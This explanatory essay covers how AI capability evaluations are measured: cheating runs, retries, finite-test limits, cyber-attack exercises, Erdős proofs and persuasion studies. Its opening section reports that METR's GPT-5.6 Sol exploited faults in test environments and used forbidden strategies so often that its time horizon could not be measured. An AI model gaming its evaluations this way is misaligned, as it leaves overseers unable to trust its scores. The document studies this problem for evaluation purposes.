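Cheating became a practical problem for METR (2026) when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate of the 50% horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

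| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not published |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It succeeds without cheating in 30, fails without cheating in 20, and passes by cheating in 50. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 60% if they discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if they count cheating as success.

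The 30% figure is how often the model does the work it was given, so it is the right figure for someone who wants to delegate such work to the model as it now behaves. But it probably understates the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of the other 50 tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. It also depends on the model's tendency to cheat, which METR believes prompts and task wording can affect.

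The 80% figure measures how often the model can get a pass from this particular grader by any means. Finding faults in a test environment is a real skill that matters for computer security, but a pass obtained that way is no evidence that the model can write the software the task asked for. The figure is also an upper limit on honest success. If evaluators fixed every fault and the model behaved as before in its other runs, it could succeed honestly in at most 80 runs, made up of the original 30 and the 50 in which it had cheated.

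Discarding the runs in which the model cheats gives its success rate when it doesn't cheat, much like Harding and Sharadin's success rate when a model tries. The 60% is a fair estimate of overall skill only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes the hardest cases and overstates its skill. Discarding Sol's cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

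METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judges from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol's software and research skills are not far beyond those of other leading models. The lowest figure fits that judgment best. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure, 11.3 hours, is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. More runs in the same environment would narrow the intervals but leave the three estimates far apart. Fixing the faults and rerunning the tasks would bring the estimates together, since there would be less cheating to classify.

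### New members of the task family

A system can keep succeeding on one set of tasks under all these changes and still fail on a new task of the same kind. In their ICML paper *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) argue that a capability is always a claim about a family of tasks, together with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. They study when a finite number of tests can support such a claim.

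If evaluators can draw tasks at random from the family, about 385 tasks are enough to estimate the average success rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, even without a theory of how the system works. Random new tasks are also good at exposing a trick that covers only part of the family. A system using a trick that works on 90% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 random ones in a row.

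Often the claim covers several environments, and evaluators want to know the success rate in each. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of environments. If they overlap, one shared set of tests can serve them all. Wu and colleagues show that the number required is then at most of the order of

(1 + V) × log(m / δ) / ε²

where m is the number of environments, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. V measures how badly the best shared set of tests fits the environment it fits worst. It is 0 if all the environments are identical. Say that 20 suppliers each apply half of a common pool of discount rules, with every rule in that half equally likely to come up. In a test that draws evenly from the whole pool, each supplier's rules appear half as often as they would in a test made for that supplier.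 V is then at most 1, so the factor 1 + V is at most 2, whereas 20 unrelated suppliers would need 20 separate tests.

Claims about every case are different. "The model can add" might mean that it never gets a sum wrong, and a model can always hide its errors among the sums that nobody tried. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for questions written as strings of n binary digits. If an evaluator makes T tests and wants to know the number of wrong answers to within M, no method of testing is reliable for every model when

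T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2)

With 40-digit strings there are about 1.1 trillion possible questions. Even after a million tests, an evaluator cannot reliably tell a perfect model from one that fails on a block of about 275,000 questions, because there is at most a one-in-four chance that the tests include a question from that block. The block makes up only one in four million questions, so the model's average score would still be excellent. The failures might not matter to a customer for that reason, but they would matter to an attacker who found the block.

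Knowledge of how a system works can make up for tests that were not run. Wu and colleagues give the example of a system known to compute a parity function, which determines whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. If the system uses the wrong positions, it is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the fault only once in 1,024 times. An evaluator who could confirm that a language model passes every sum to a tested calculator would have similar reason to trust it on untested sums. Without such a link between tested and untested cases, a finite number of tests can support a claim about average performance but not a claim that the system never makes a mistake.

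### Whether many tricks make a skill

One reply is that a large enough collection of tricks may be a skill. People multiply partly by remembering tables, and an experienced negotiator may know dozens of moves that each work on certain opponents. Harding and Sharadin accept that a man who has memorised every Ming vase has a skill.

A collection of memorised answers can count as a general skill if it covers the task family. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a system that had memorised all their products could multiply two-digit numbers by any reasonable standard. But there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and a system that knew only the smaller table could not multiply in general, no matter how many times it recited that table correctly. The range of tasks a system can do therefore has to be as wide as the claim made about it, which evaluators can check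 by testing it on new tasks drawn at random from the family.

A purchasing assistant might know 40 arguments, each of which works on a different 2% of suppliers, while a rival has one flexible method that works on 80%. Both would succeed with 80% of new suppliers, and a customer placing one order would have no reason to prefer either. Outside the range of the test, the flexible method might also work on hotels or landlords, while the 40 arguments probably would not. If that matters, the claim should cover hotels and landlords and the test should include them.

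Deciding who sets the range is harder. A developer who sets it after seeing the results can limit it to cases where the system did well, and a critic can widen it until any system fails. Ball and colleagues add that experience with people is a poor guide to which changes will be trivial for a model. The sensible choice is to base the range on the intended use and publish it before the test. A buyer, for example, can take tasks from its own records. For a safety claim, the worst case matters more than the average because an attacker can choose the task.

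The range of tasks tested also limits what a result can support. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. Even a perfectly measured eight-hour horizon on these tasks would not show that a model could do legal work that takes a lawyer eight hours.

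### A test plan for the purchasing assistant

The workshop's engineers could use these methods to find out whether their assistant can negotiate. They first have to turn "can negotiate" into a testable claim: the assistant gets at least 10% off in at least 70% of first orders of $500 to $5,000 with suppliers in the trade directory. They write this down before any runs, then pick 120 suppliers at random from the directory and build a simulated copy of each from its published discount rules.

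| Part of the test | Suppliers | Runs per supplier | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wording, order and surroundings | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Standard order | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| Standard order, reworded | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| Standard order, new quantities and prices | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| Standard order, unrelated messages and old invoices added | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| All three changes together | 120 | 3 | 360 |
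| An agent that does nothing | 120 | 1 | 120 |

The first row tests the claim itself. The pass mark is 93 discounts out of 120, because an assistant with a true success rate of 70% would reach it less than 5% of the time. An assistant with a true rate of 80% would reach it about 79% of the time. Each supplier is used for only one run because the claim is about suppliers in general.

The engineers use the next five rows to look for the cause of any weakness. If the assistant's results vary about as much as those of the programming assistants in the earlier comparison, the engineers have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 10 points from the standard order in each altered condition. That figure uses a significance level of 1.25% instead of 5% for each of the four comparisons, to limit the risk of a false alarm. The engineers include the combined condition because, in Lia and Dipta's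 tests, 18.9% of the kinds of failure that agents showed when all the hazards were present did not appear under any single hazard.

If the assistant succeeds on all three standard runs with a supplier but fails on all three altered ones, the engineers run the altered version ten more times. Ten more failures would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 26% on the altered version with that supplier. Even one success would show that the assistant can still sometimes get the discount on that version.

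The engineers read the discount off the final invoice instead of relying on the assistant's own account. They also read all 120 conversations from the first row. If the assistant got a discount by exploiting a fault in the simulation, they report the total three ways, with those runs counted as failures, left out, and counted as successes. If the agent that does nothing is ever scored as successful, they must repair the grader and start again.

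A pass would support a claim about the average supplier in the directory, as simulated, but not about every supplier. Even 120 successes out of 120 would be consistent with the assistant failing with one in 40 suppliers. But the plan would make it easy to detect an assistant that could only cite an expired offer. If 15% of suppliers had a rule like the one in January, and the trick worked 90% of the time on those, the assistant would get about 16 discounts out of 120.

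## When one success is enough

The workshop wants discounts on most of its orders, so its purchasing assistant needs a high success rate. Other goals need only one success. A mathematical proof is valid even if a hundred attempts failed before it, and an intruder needs to copy a company's customer records only once. For goals like these, a system that fails 19 times out of 20 can still be very useful or very dangerous.

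One verified success also proves that the task is possible for the system. Whether a low success rate matters in practice depends on whether someone can recognise a success, whether failed attempts take little time and money, and whether they can try again after a failure.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each run of the programming assistant has an independent probability p = 5% of fixing a stubborn bug. By the pass@k formula, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 64% for 20 runs and 95% for 59.

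On average it takes 1/p runs to get a success. If each run costs c, the average cost of a success is therefore

c / p

If each run costs $4 and succeeds 5% of the time, the repair costs $80 on average ($4/0.05). That is cheap for a fault the maintainers had been unable to fix for months.

The $80 figure assumes that a reliable set of tests picks out the good repair for free. If a programmer has to spend $50 worth of time reading each proposed repair, the cost rises to $54/0.05, or $1,080. An imperfect automatic check causes a different problem. Suppose it accepts every correct repair but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted repairs that are correct is then

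p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p and f both at 5%, only 51% of the accepted repairs are correct. If p is 0.1% instead, the share falls to 2%, so the check has to be more accurate when successes are rarer.

Some failures also end the attempts. Say that each time the purchasing assistant asks one supplier for a discount, it succeeds with probability p = 10%, and with probability d = 5% it annoys the supplier so much that the supplier closes the account. Otherwise it can ask again, with the same chances as before. If P is the chance that it ever gets the discount, then

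P = p + (1 − p − d)P

which gives

P = p / (p + d)

or 67% in this case. Here is the result for other values of d, with p still at 10%:

| Chance that an attempt ends the series (d) | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row every failure is final, so the assistant has only one attempt. In the middle rows, more attempts raise the chance of success, but never above the figure shown.

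### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics meets all three conditions unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and a model can try the same problem again.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduces a benchmark where one success is enough in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked those he considered most interesting and difficult. The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate program then checks that the proof is complete and proves exactly the required statement.

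Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom apply the c/p formula to this result in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs roughly $10,000, which they suggest may be modest for an important open problem.

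That price is for someone who would be happy with a solution to any problem of this kind. Someone who wants a particular problem solved can't expect to get it by paying for 33 attempts, as Epoch's further tests of Astra show. These used larger budgets and varied the harness, so Epoch doesn't count them towards the benchmark score. Over all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems:

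| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems and in none of 172 on the 56 others. The 3% score is therefore an average over a few problems that Astra solves often and many that it may have almost no chance of solving. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs for problem 74 contain three different arguments, which would mean that Astra was not just repeating one lucky line of thought.

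Retries reached a similar limit on FrontierMath, an older Epoch benchmark of difficult problems with known answers. When GPT-5 was a leading model, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, were solved at least once. It expected that share to level off below 70% with further runs of those models.

Problem 1 shows how much the budget matters. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set of whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but each extra number doubles the largest. Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on this doubling by more than a fixed factor, and Astra disproved it. It first did so during the benchmark run, at a cost of $405. Epoch had not yet seen Astra's prices and had used those of a cheaper model, so the attempts had nearly twice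 the intended budget. Epoch later corrected for this and left the result out of the score. The disproof is valid whatever it cost, but whether it counts towards the success rate depends on the budget limit.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five problems. This is more than four times the benchmark's figure, and most of the attempts were on problems that Astra never solved.

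### Publishing only the successes

Developers seldom publish their failures in detail. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* gives an estimated cost of $2,000 for generating all ten solutions, or $200 each. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that Astra had also failed on other major problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company did not disclose how many problems Astra failed to solve or what those attempts cost.

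Astra solved 83% of the problems if OpenAI tried 12, and 1% if it tried 1,000, but the announcement would have looked the same either way. Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements like this "a numerator without a denominator", and their own data show how much such an announcement can leave out. If Epoch had published only the cheapest successful attempt on each of the five problems, the reported total cost would have been $1,586, less than 1% of what it spent.

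Selection of this kind doesn't weaken a proof. The ten solutions are evidence that Astra can solve open problems, no matter how many others it failed to solve, but they are poor evidence of how often it can. Selection is a problem when the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, because a long search will then turn up errors that look like successes.

Lean makes such errors rare but does not eliminate them. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four. For the other three, it settled only some parts or a variant, or the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density".

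### Three successes in ten

One success is also enough when the harm it causes cannot be undone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. No model had done so before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

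These counts show that the models can complete the exercise, but the success rates remain very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%, because a model with a true rate of about 7% would succeed three or more times only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of about 65% would succeed three or fewer times just as rarely. The interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first.

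A direct comparison is also inconclusive. If two models with the same success rate succeeded nine times in 20 runs between them, those successes would split six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60% and 30%. AISI had other reasons to consider the newer version of Mythos Preview stronger, including its results on a second exercise.

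The exact success rate may matter less to someone who needs only one success. A 95% chance of completing the exercise at least once would require 42 attempts at a 7% success rate and three at 65%, and either number may be feasible.

But real attackers may not get that many attempts. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alert, so d is zero in the exercise. If p is 30% and defenders permanently shut the attacker out after one in seven failures, d is 10% and the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 75%. If every failure ends the attack, the chance is 30%. A defended network would probably also lower p, and AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

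### What repeated failure rules out

When a system fails every run, the natural conclusion is that it can't do the task. The data support only an upper limit on its success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

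The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

For Astra's 172 failures on the unsolved Erdős problems, the rule gives an average success rate of at most 1.7% per attempt. The limit for any single problem is much looser, because Astra attempted each one two to five times. After three failures on a problem, the success rate on that problem could still be as high as 63%.

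Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the rule to define when a model cannot solve a problem. The model must fail all 128 attempts, which means its success rate is probably below 2.3%. They call a problem feasible if the rate is at least one in eight. These thresholds suit their study of how training changes models, but the lower one is too lenient for judging whether a model is dangerous. A model with a 1% success rate would have a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

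The same study explains how a task that looks impossible can quickly become feasible. If a task has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the task in 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of runs. Most tests of 128 runs would record no success. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model completes the task in 0.7^5, or 17%, of runs. Repeated failure by one version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the next version will fail. On AISI's second exercise, the first version of Mythos Preview did not succeed, but the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs.

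The upper limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. Epoch's models had to write their proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than finding them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite. A model that found such a proof in Epoch's test would probably have run out of money before submitting it. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI. That is 12 more than Astra solved in Epoch's initial tests.

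### Failures that come from the test

Some failures would disappear if someone changed the prompt or fixed a bug. An evaluator estimating how much harm a model could do has to allow for this, because someone who steals the model or has plenty of time can make those changes.

In guidelines published in 2024, METR called a failure spurious if it was unrelated to the model's underlying ability and had an easy fix that would work on nearly all tasks. Examples are a harness cutting off part of the instructions and a model refusing on ethical grounds. Evaluators could fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, stayed in the results if attempts to fix them during practice had not worked.

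The choice between these options can change a result substantially. Suppose a model succeeds in one run out of ten, fails five through its own mistakes, and fails the other four because the harness cut off the instructions. Its success rate is 10% if the evaluator leaves the results alone, 17% if they drop the four faulty runs, and 50% if they count those runs as successes. The 50% figure is a cautious upper limit for a safety decision but a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed. Repairing the harness and rerunning those four would give a better estimate.

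Correcting only failures inflates scores, because faults can also make a wrong answer pass. METR's guidelines allowed corrections for these false passes but set stricter conditions, since a developer could otherwise explain away evidence that its model was dangerous. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

METR's later practice was more restrained. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it reviewed many failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and published the higher one as a check. It called the procedure "highly biased" because it had examined only failures. Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two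 models hardly changed. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR again published alternative figures beside its standard one, this time to account for runs in which the model had cheated.

### Whether this standard makes every system dangerous

Critics can object that if one success is enough to call a system dangerous, then every system is dangerous. Even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks its words at random, has some chance of producing any harmful text. And since no number of failures can bring the upper limit on a system's chance of success down to zero, no test could show that a system is safe.

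A low success rate is dangerous only if someone can afford enough attempts to make a success likely. Nobody could afford enough attempts with UNIFORM, which has odds of about 1 in 10^47 of producing a particular ten-token answer. Even if each attempt cost only a billionth of a cent, a success would cost about 10^36 dollars on average, and the user would still need some way to recognise it.

It can be hard to show by testing that successes are rare enough. Suppose that an attacker can make 100 attempts, and that a regulator will accept a 5% chance that at least one succeeds. The success rate must then be no higher than about 0.05%. To show this with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 5,840 runs without a success. With the same 5% limit and 95% confidence, the evaluator always needs about 58 times as many runs as the attacker has attempts. Running 5,840 tests is feasible if each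 is a short question to a chatbot, but at $300 per run they would cost about $1.75 million.

If testing can't establish a low enough upper limit on p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, a developer can try to raise d, the chance that an attempt gets the attacker permanently blocked. Suppose that 300 runs without a success have shown that p is at most 1%, and that monitoring catches and permanently blocks the attacker on 20% of attempts. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then at most 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. This limit doesn't hold if the attacker can open a new account and keep trying.

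A low success rate is reassuring when a danger requires far more than one success. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered whether an AI system could acquire and defend the resources it needs to run independently of people. It judged that a system trying to do this while avoiding the police and fraud investigators would have to be reliable at much more complex work than current systems could manage.

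A success rate alone can't show which of two systems is more dangerous. A system that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, while one that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 30% chance if it gets only one attempt.

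## Feats that work only on people who have not met them before

People may become harder to persuade, fool or beat after the first attempt, unlike a mathematical problem, which stays equally hard. A clerk who has once accepted the purchasing assistant's expired offer may check the date on the next one, and a player who has lost to a game-playing program may come back with a better plan. Many experiments in which AI systems persuade people, pass for human or win games involve naive users, who have not yet met the system or its tricks. If the success rate falls once those users gain experience, the earlier successes may have reflected their inexperience rather than a capability of the system.

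### Whether first meetings count

One reason to count such successes is that first meetings are very common in real life. A fraudster who empties someone's bank account does not need the victim to believe the same story twice. If a chatbot persuades a parent to vaccinate a child, the child stays vaccinated even if the parent would see through the same argument next year. Human skills often work this way too, and a pickpocket is still skilled even if his victims watch their pockets afterwards.

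The argument against counting such a feat as a capability is that the success may come from the opponent's ignorance rather than the performer's skill. A chess player who knows only the four-move checkmate, a trap that beats many beginners and hardly anyone else, wins because beginners don't know the defence. Anyone else who memorised the same moves would win about as often, so it would be misleading to say that he can beat people at chess. An AI system that wins arguments only until people notice its habits may likewise owe much of its success to what they don't yet know.

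Evaluators can partly measure how much an AI system's success depends on people's inexperience by trying something much simpler, such as a fixed script, on similar people. If the script persuades them as often as the system does, the system adds little. If the script fails, inexperience alone can't explain the system's success.

Success always depends partly on the target, since even a good locksmith can open only some locks. A claim of ability should therefore name the population it covers. "Persuades first-time users" may be true and useful when "persuades people" is false, just as the chess player can truthfully claim to beat beginners who have never seen his trap. On Jaster's success view, naming the population helps settle which possible cases are relevant.

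A full description of the population covers what people have experienced, what others have told them, and when the test took place. Someone who first used a chatbot in 2026 had probably heard far more about chatbots than a first-time user in 2019. As with the range of tasks, evaluators should name the population before the test, so that nobody can narrow it afterwards to fit the results. Readers can then ask how many such people there are.

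### Ten questions with the same persuader

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasion changes as people get used to the persuader. In the first experiment, 888 people took an online quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. 180 people took the quiz alone, 354 chatted with another participant who tried to persuade them, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

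For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful. They earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for. Earlier comparisons had often used human persuaders with nothing to gain, which may have made AI look better than it was.

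| | No persuader | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader, all questions | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Followed the persuader when it was right | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed the persuader when it was wrong | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Answered correctly when the persuader was right | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Answered correctly when the persuader was wrong | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

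The persuader's side was assigned at random, so someone who ignored the persuader would still have agreed with that side about half the time. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised agreement by about 17 percentage points and human persuaders by about 10.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was largest on the first question, when quiz takers followed it about 13 points more often. Claude then lost about 1.0 point with each further question, while the human persuaders did not decline. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the human level and lost about 0.8 points per question. That comparison is weaker because the second experiment had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues used those from the first.

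If the fall was steady, Claude was only about 4 points ahead of the paid human persuaders by the tenth question, and DeepSeek had lost its lead. But Claude was still persuasive. Its average of 67.5% would imply a fall from about 72% to about 63%, which is 13 points higher than if people had ignored it. Claude's ability to persuade people therefore held up much better over ten questions than its advantage over the paid humans.

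Most of the fall came when the models argued for wrong answers. Claude lost 1.58 points per question when it was wrong and 0.45 when it was right. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the smaller one may also be real, and it would add up to about 4 points over the quiz. DeepSeek's figures were similar.

People seem to have learned from noticing when Claude argued for a wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Part of this drop could arise because well-informed people are both more likely to notice a wrong argument and harder to persuade. But that would also be true with human persuaders, and for them the rate only fell from 60.0% to 59.1%.

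Claude's style may also have contributed. It used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", and these were associated with greater success. Liu and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance, so the results are suggestive at best. Such confident language may backfire once listeners have seen it used with a wrong answer.

The advantage shrank as people got to know one persuader over ten questions in one sitting, but ten questions are too few to show where the decline ends. If it continued at the same rate, Claude would be level with humans at about the fourteenth question, though the decline could just as well flatten out before then. The quiz takers also didn't come back on another day or meet a different AI persuader, so they may have learned to distrust this partner, AI persuaders in general, or only the advice in this quiz. The persuader was also wrong about half the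 time by design, and a model that was usually right might keep its influence for much longer.

### Judges who play more than once

In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public version online with conversations of up to five minutes, and let people play repeatedly. In the 4,730 games they analysed, judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt for a human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people.

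Judges who had played more games were better at recognising both humans and machines, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The published results for first games and for all games allow a rough calculation of how often each kind of partner passed as human in later games. "Dragon" and "November" are code names for two of the GPT-4 prompts, and ELIZA is a much older chatbot.

| Partner | Judged human in first games | Judged human in later games |
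|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Dragon | 51% of 709 | about 43% of 146 |
| GPT-4, November | 43% of 87 | about 28% of 359 |
| ELIZA | 15% of 39 | about 24% of 132 |
| Human | 63% of 308 | about 68% of 485 |

Of Dragon's 855 games, 709 were first games, so its results in first games could hardly have differed much from its overall results. Jones and Bergen note that the two were similar. Chance could explain Dragon's drop between first and later games, but it is a less plausible explanation for November's. Volunteers chose how often to play, so those who stayed may have been more perceptive from the start, although Jones and Bergen's statistical model allowed for some differences between players.

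Judges who knew something about language models also did better, mainly compared with those who knew nothing. But in a controlled test with 500 people, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges who said they knew more were no more accurate. Each person played only once, so the test could not measure the effect of practice.

A system may pass a Turing test because it imitates people well or because the judges are credulous. To tell these apart, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges who were credulous or guessing would accept ELIZA as human about as often as GPT-4. In the 2024 test, the judges accepted ELIZA 22% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time, so GPT-4 was doing something that ELIZA could not. Credulity doesn't explain all of ELIZA's 22% either, because some judges in the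 earlier test took it for a human on the grounds that it was too bad to be a modern AI.

Using ELIZA as a control accounts for judges' credulity but not their inexperience, because a judge can be alert enough to reject ELIZA and still know nothing about how the newer system tends to behave.

The same researchers later ran a harder version of the test, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. Each judge talked to a person and an AI at the same time and had to pick the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a character to play. They picked it 36% of the time without that prompt, and picked ELIZA 23% of the time.

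These judges were often fooled even though they knew that one of their two partners was a machine. Models also passed in a separate replication that allowed 15 minutes instead of five, but those judges were still meeting them for the first time. The 73% figure supports a claim about brief conversations with strangers. It does not show how a judge would do after meeting GPT-4.5 in the same character twenty times.

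### What people need in order to learn

People improve little with experience if they never find out when they were wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair was written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, which had continued the same passage. Participants who learned the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end.

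Only the group that received feedback improved over time. Its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per pair, enough to take someone from 55% correct to roughly 75% by the end. Without feedback, participants were least accurate when they felt most certain. Some were consistently wrong, probably because they had settled on a bad rule and nothing prompted them to drop it. Outside an experiment, people who mistake a machine for a human seldom find out, so the public may learn less from many conversations with chatbots than one might expect.

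Groups can improve quickly when members share what they notice. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, had children at a summer camp play a game where they chatted with one another and with AI impersonators of each player, then voted out the suspected machines. The children voted correctly 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, although the impersonators had more personal information by then. Two researchers who read the transcripts found the machines about equally easy to spot on both days, which suggests that the children had improved.

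The children also changed their methods. Messages that used information the AI lacked, such as a question about the colour of the wall, rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of the total. Messages that coordinated votes nearly doubled. The study is small, and in a simple comparison, the difference between the two days could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The children may also have become better at the game itself.

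People can also learn to resist a system's persuasion before they meet it. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, gave some of their 274 participants a tutorial in which they played a language model in training and saw examples of how models persuade. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then met an AI agent that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money for no particular reason, or recommended hotels. The odds that the agent succeeded were 42% lower with people who had taken the tutorial. If it would otherwise have persuaded half of them, it would now persuade about 37%. The tutorial probably helped, but the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

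### Persuasion that survives disclosure

In some cases, people stick with a choice even after learning how an AI system influenced it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue in which a fifth of the books were randomly marked as sponsored. Shoppers who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those who talked to an AI model instructed to promote the sponsored books.

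The shoppers then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and about a third kept the book. They were then told which books were sponsored and chose again. In the groups where the AI had actively promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept the book still wanted it.

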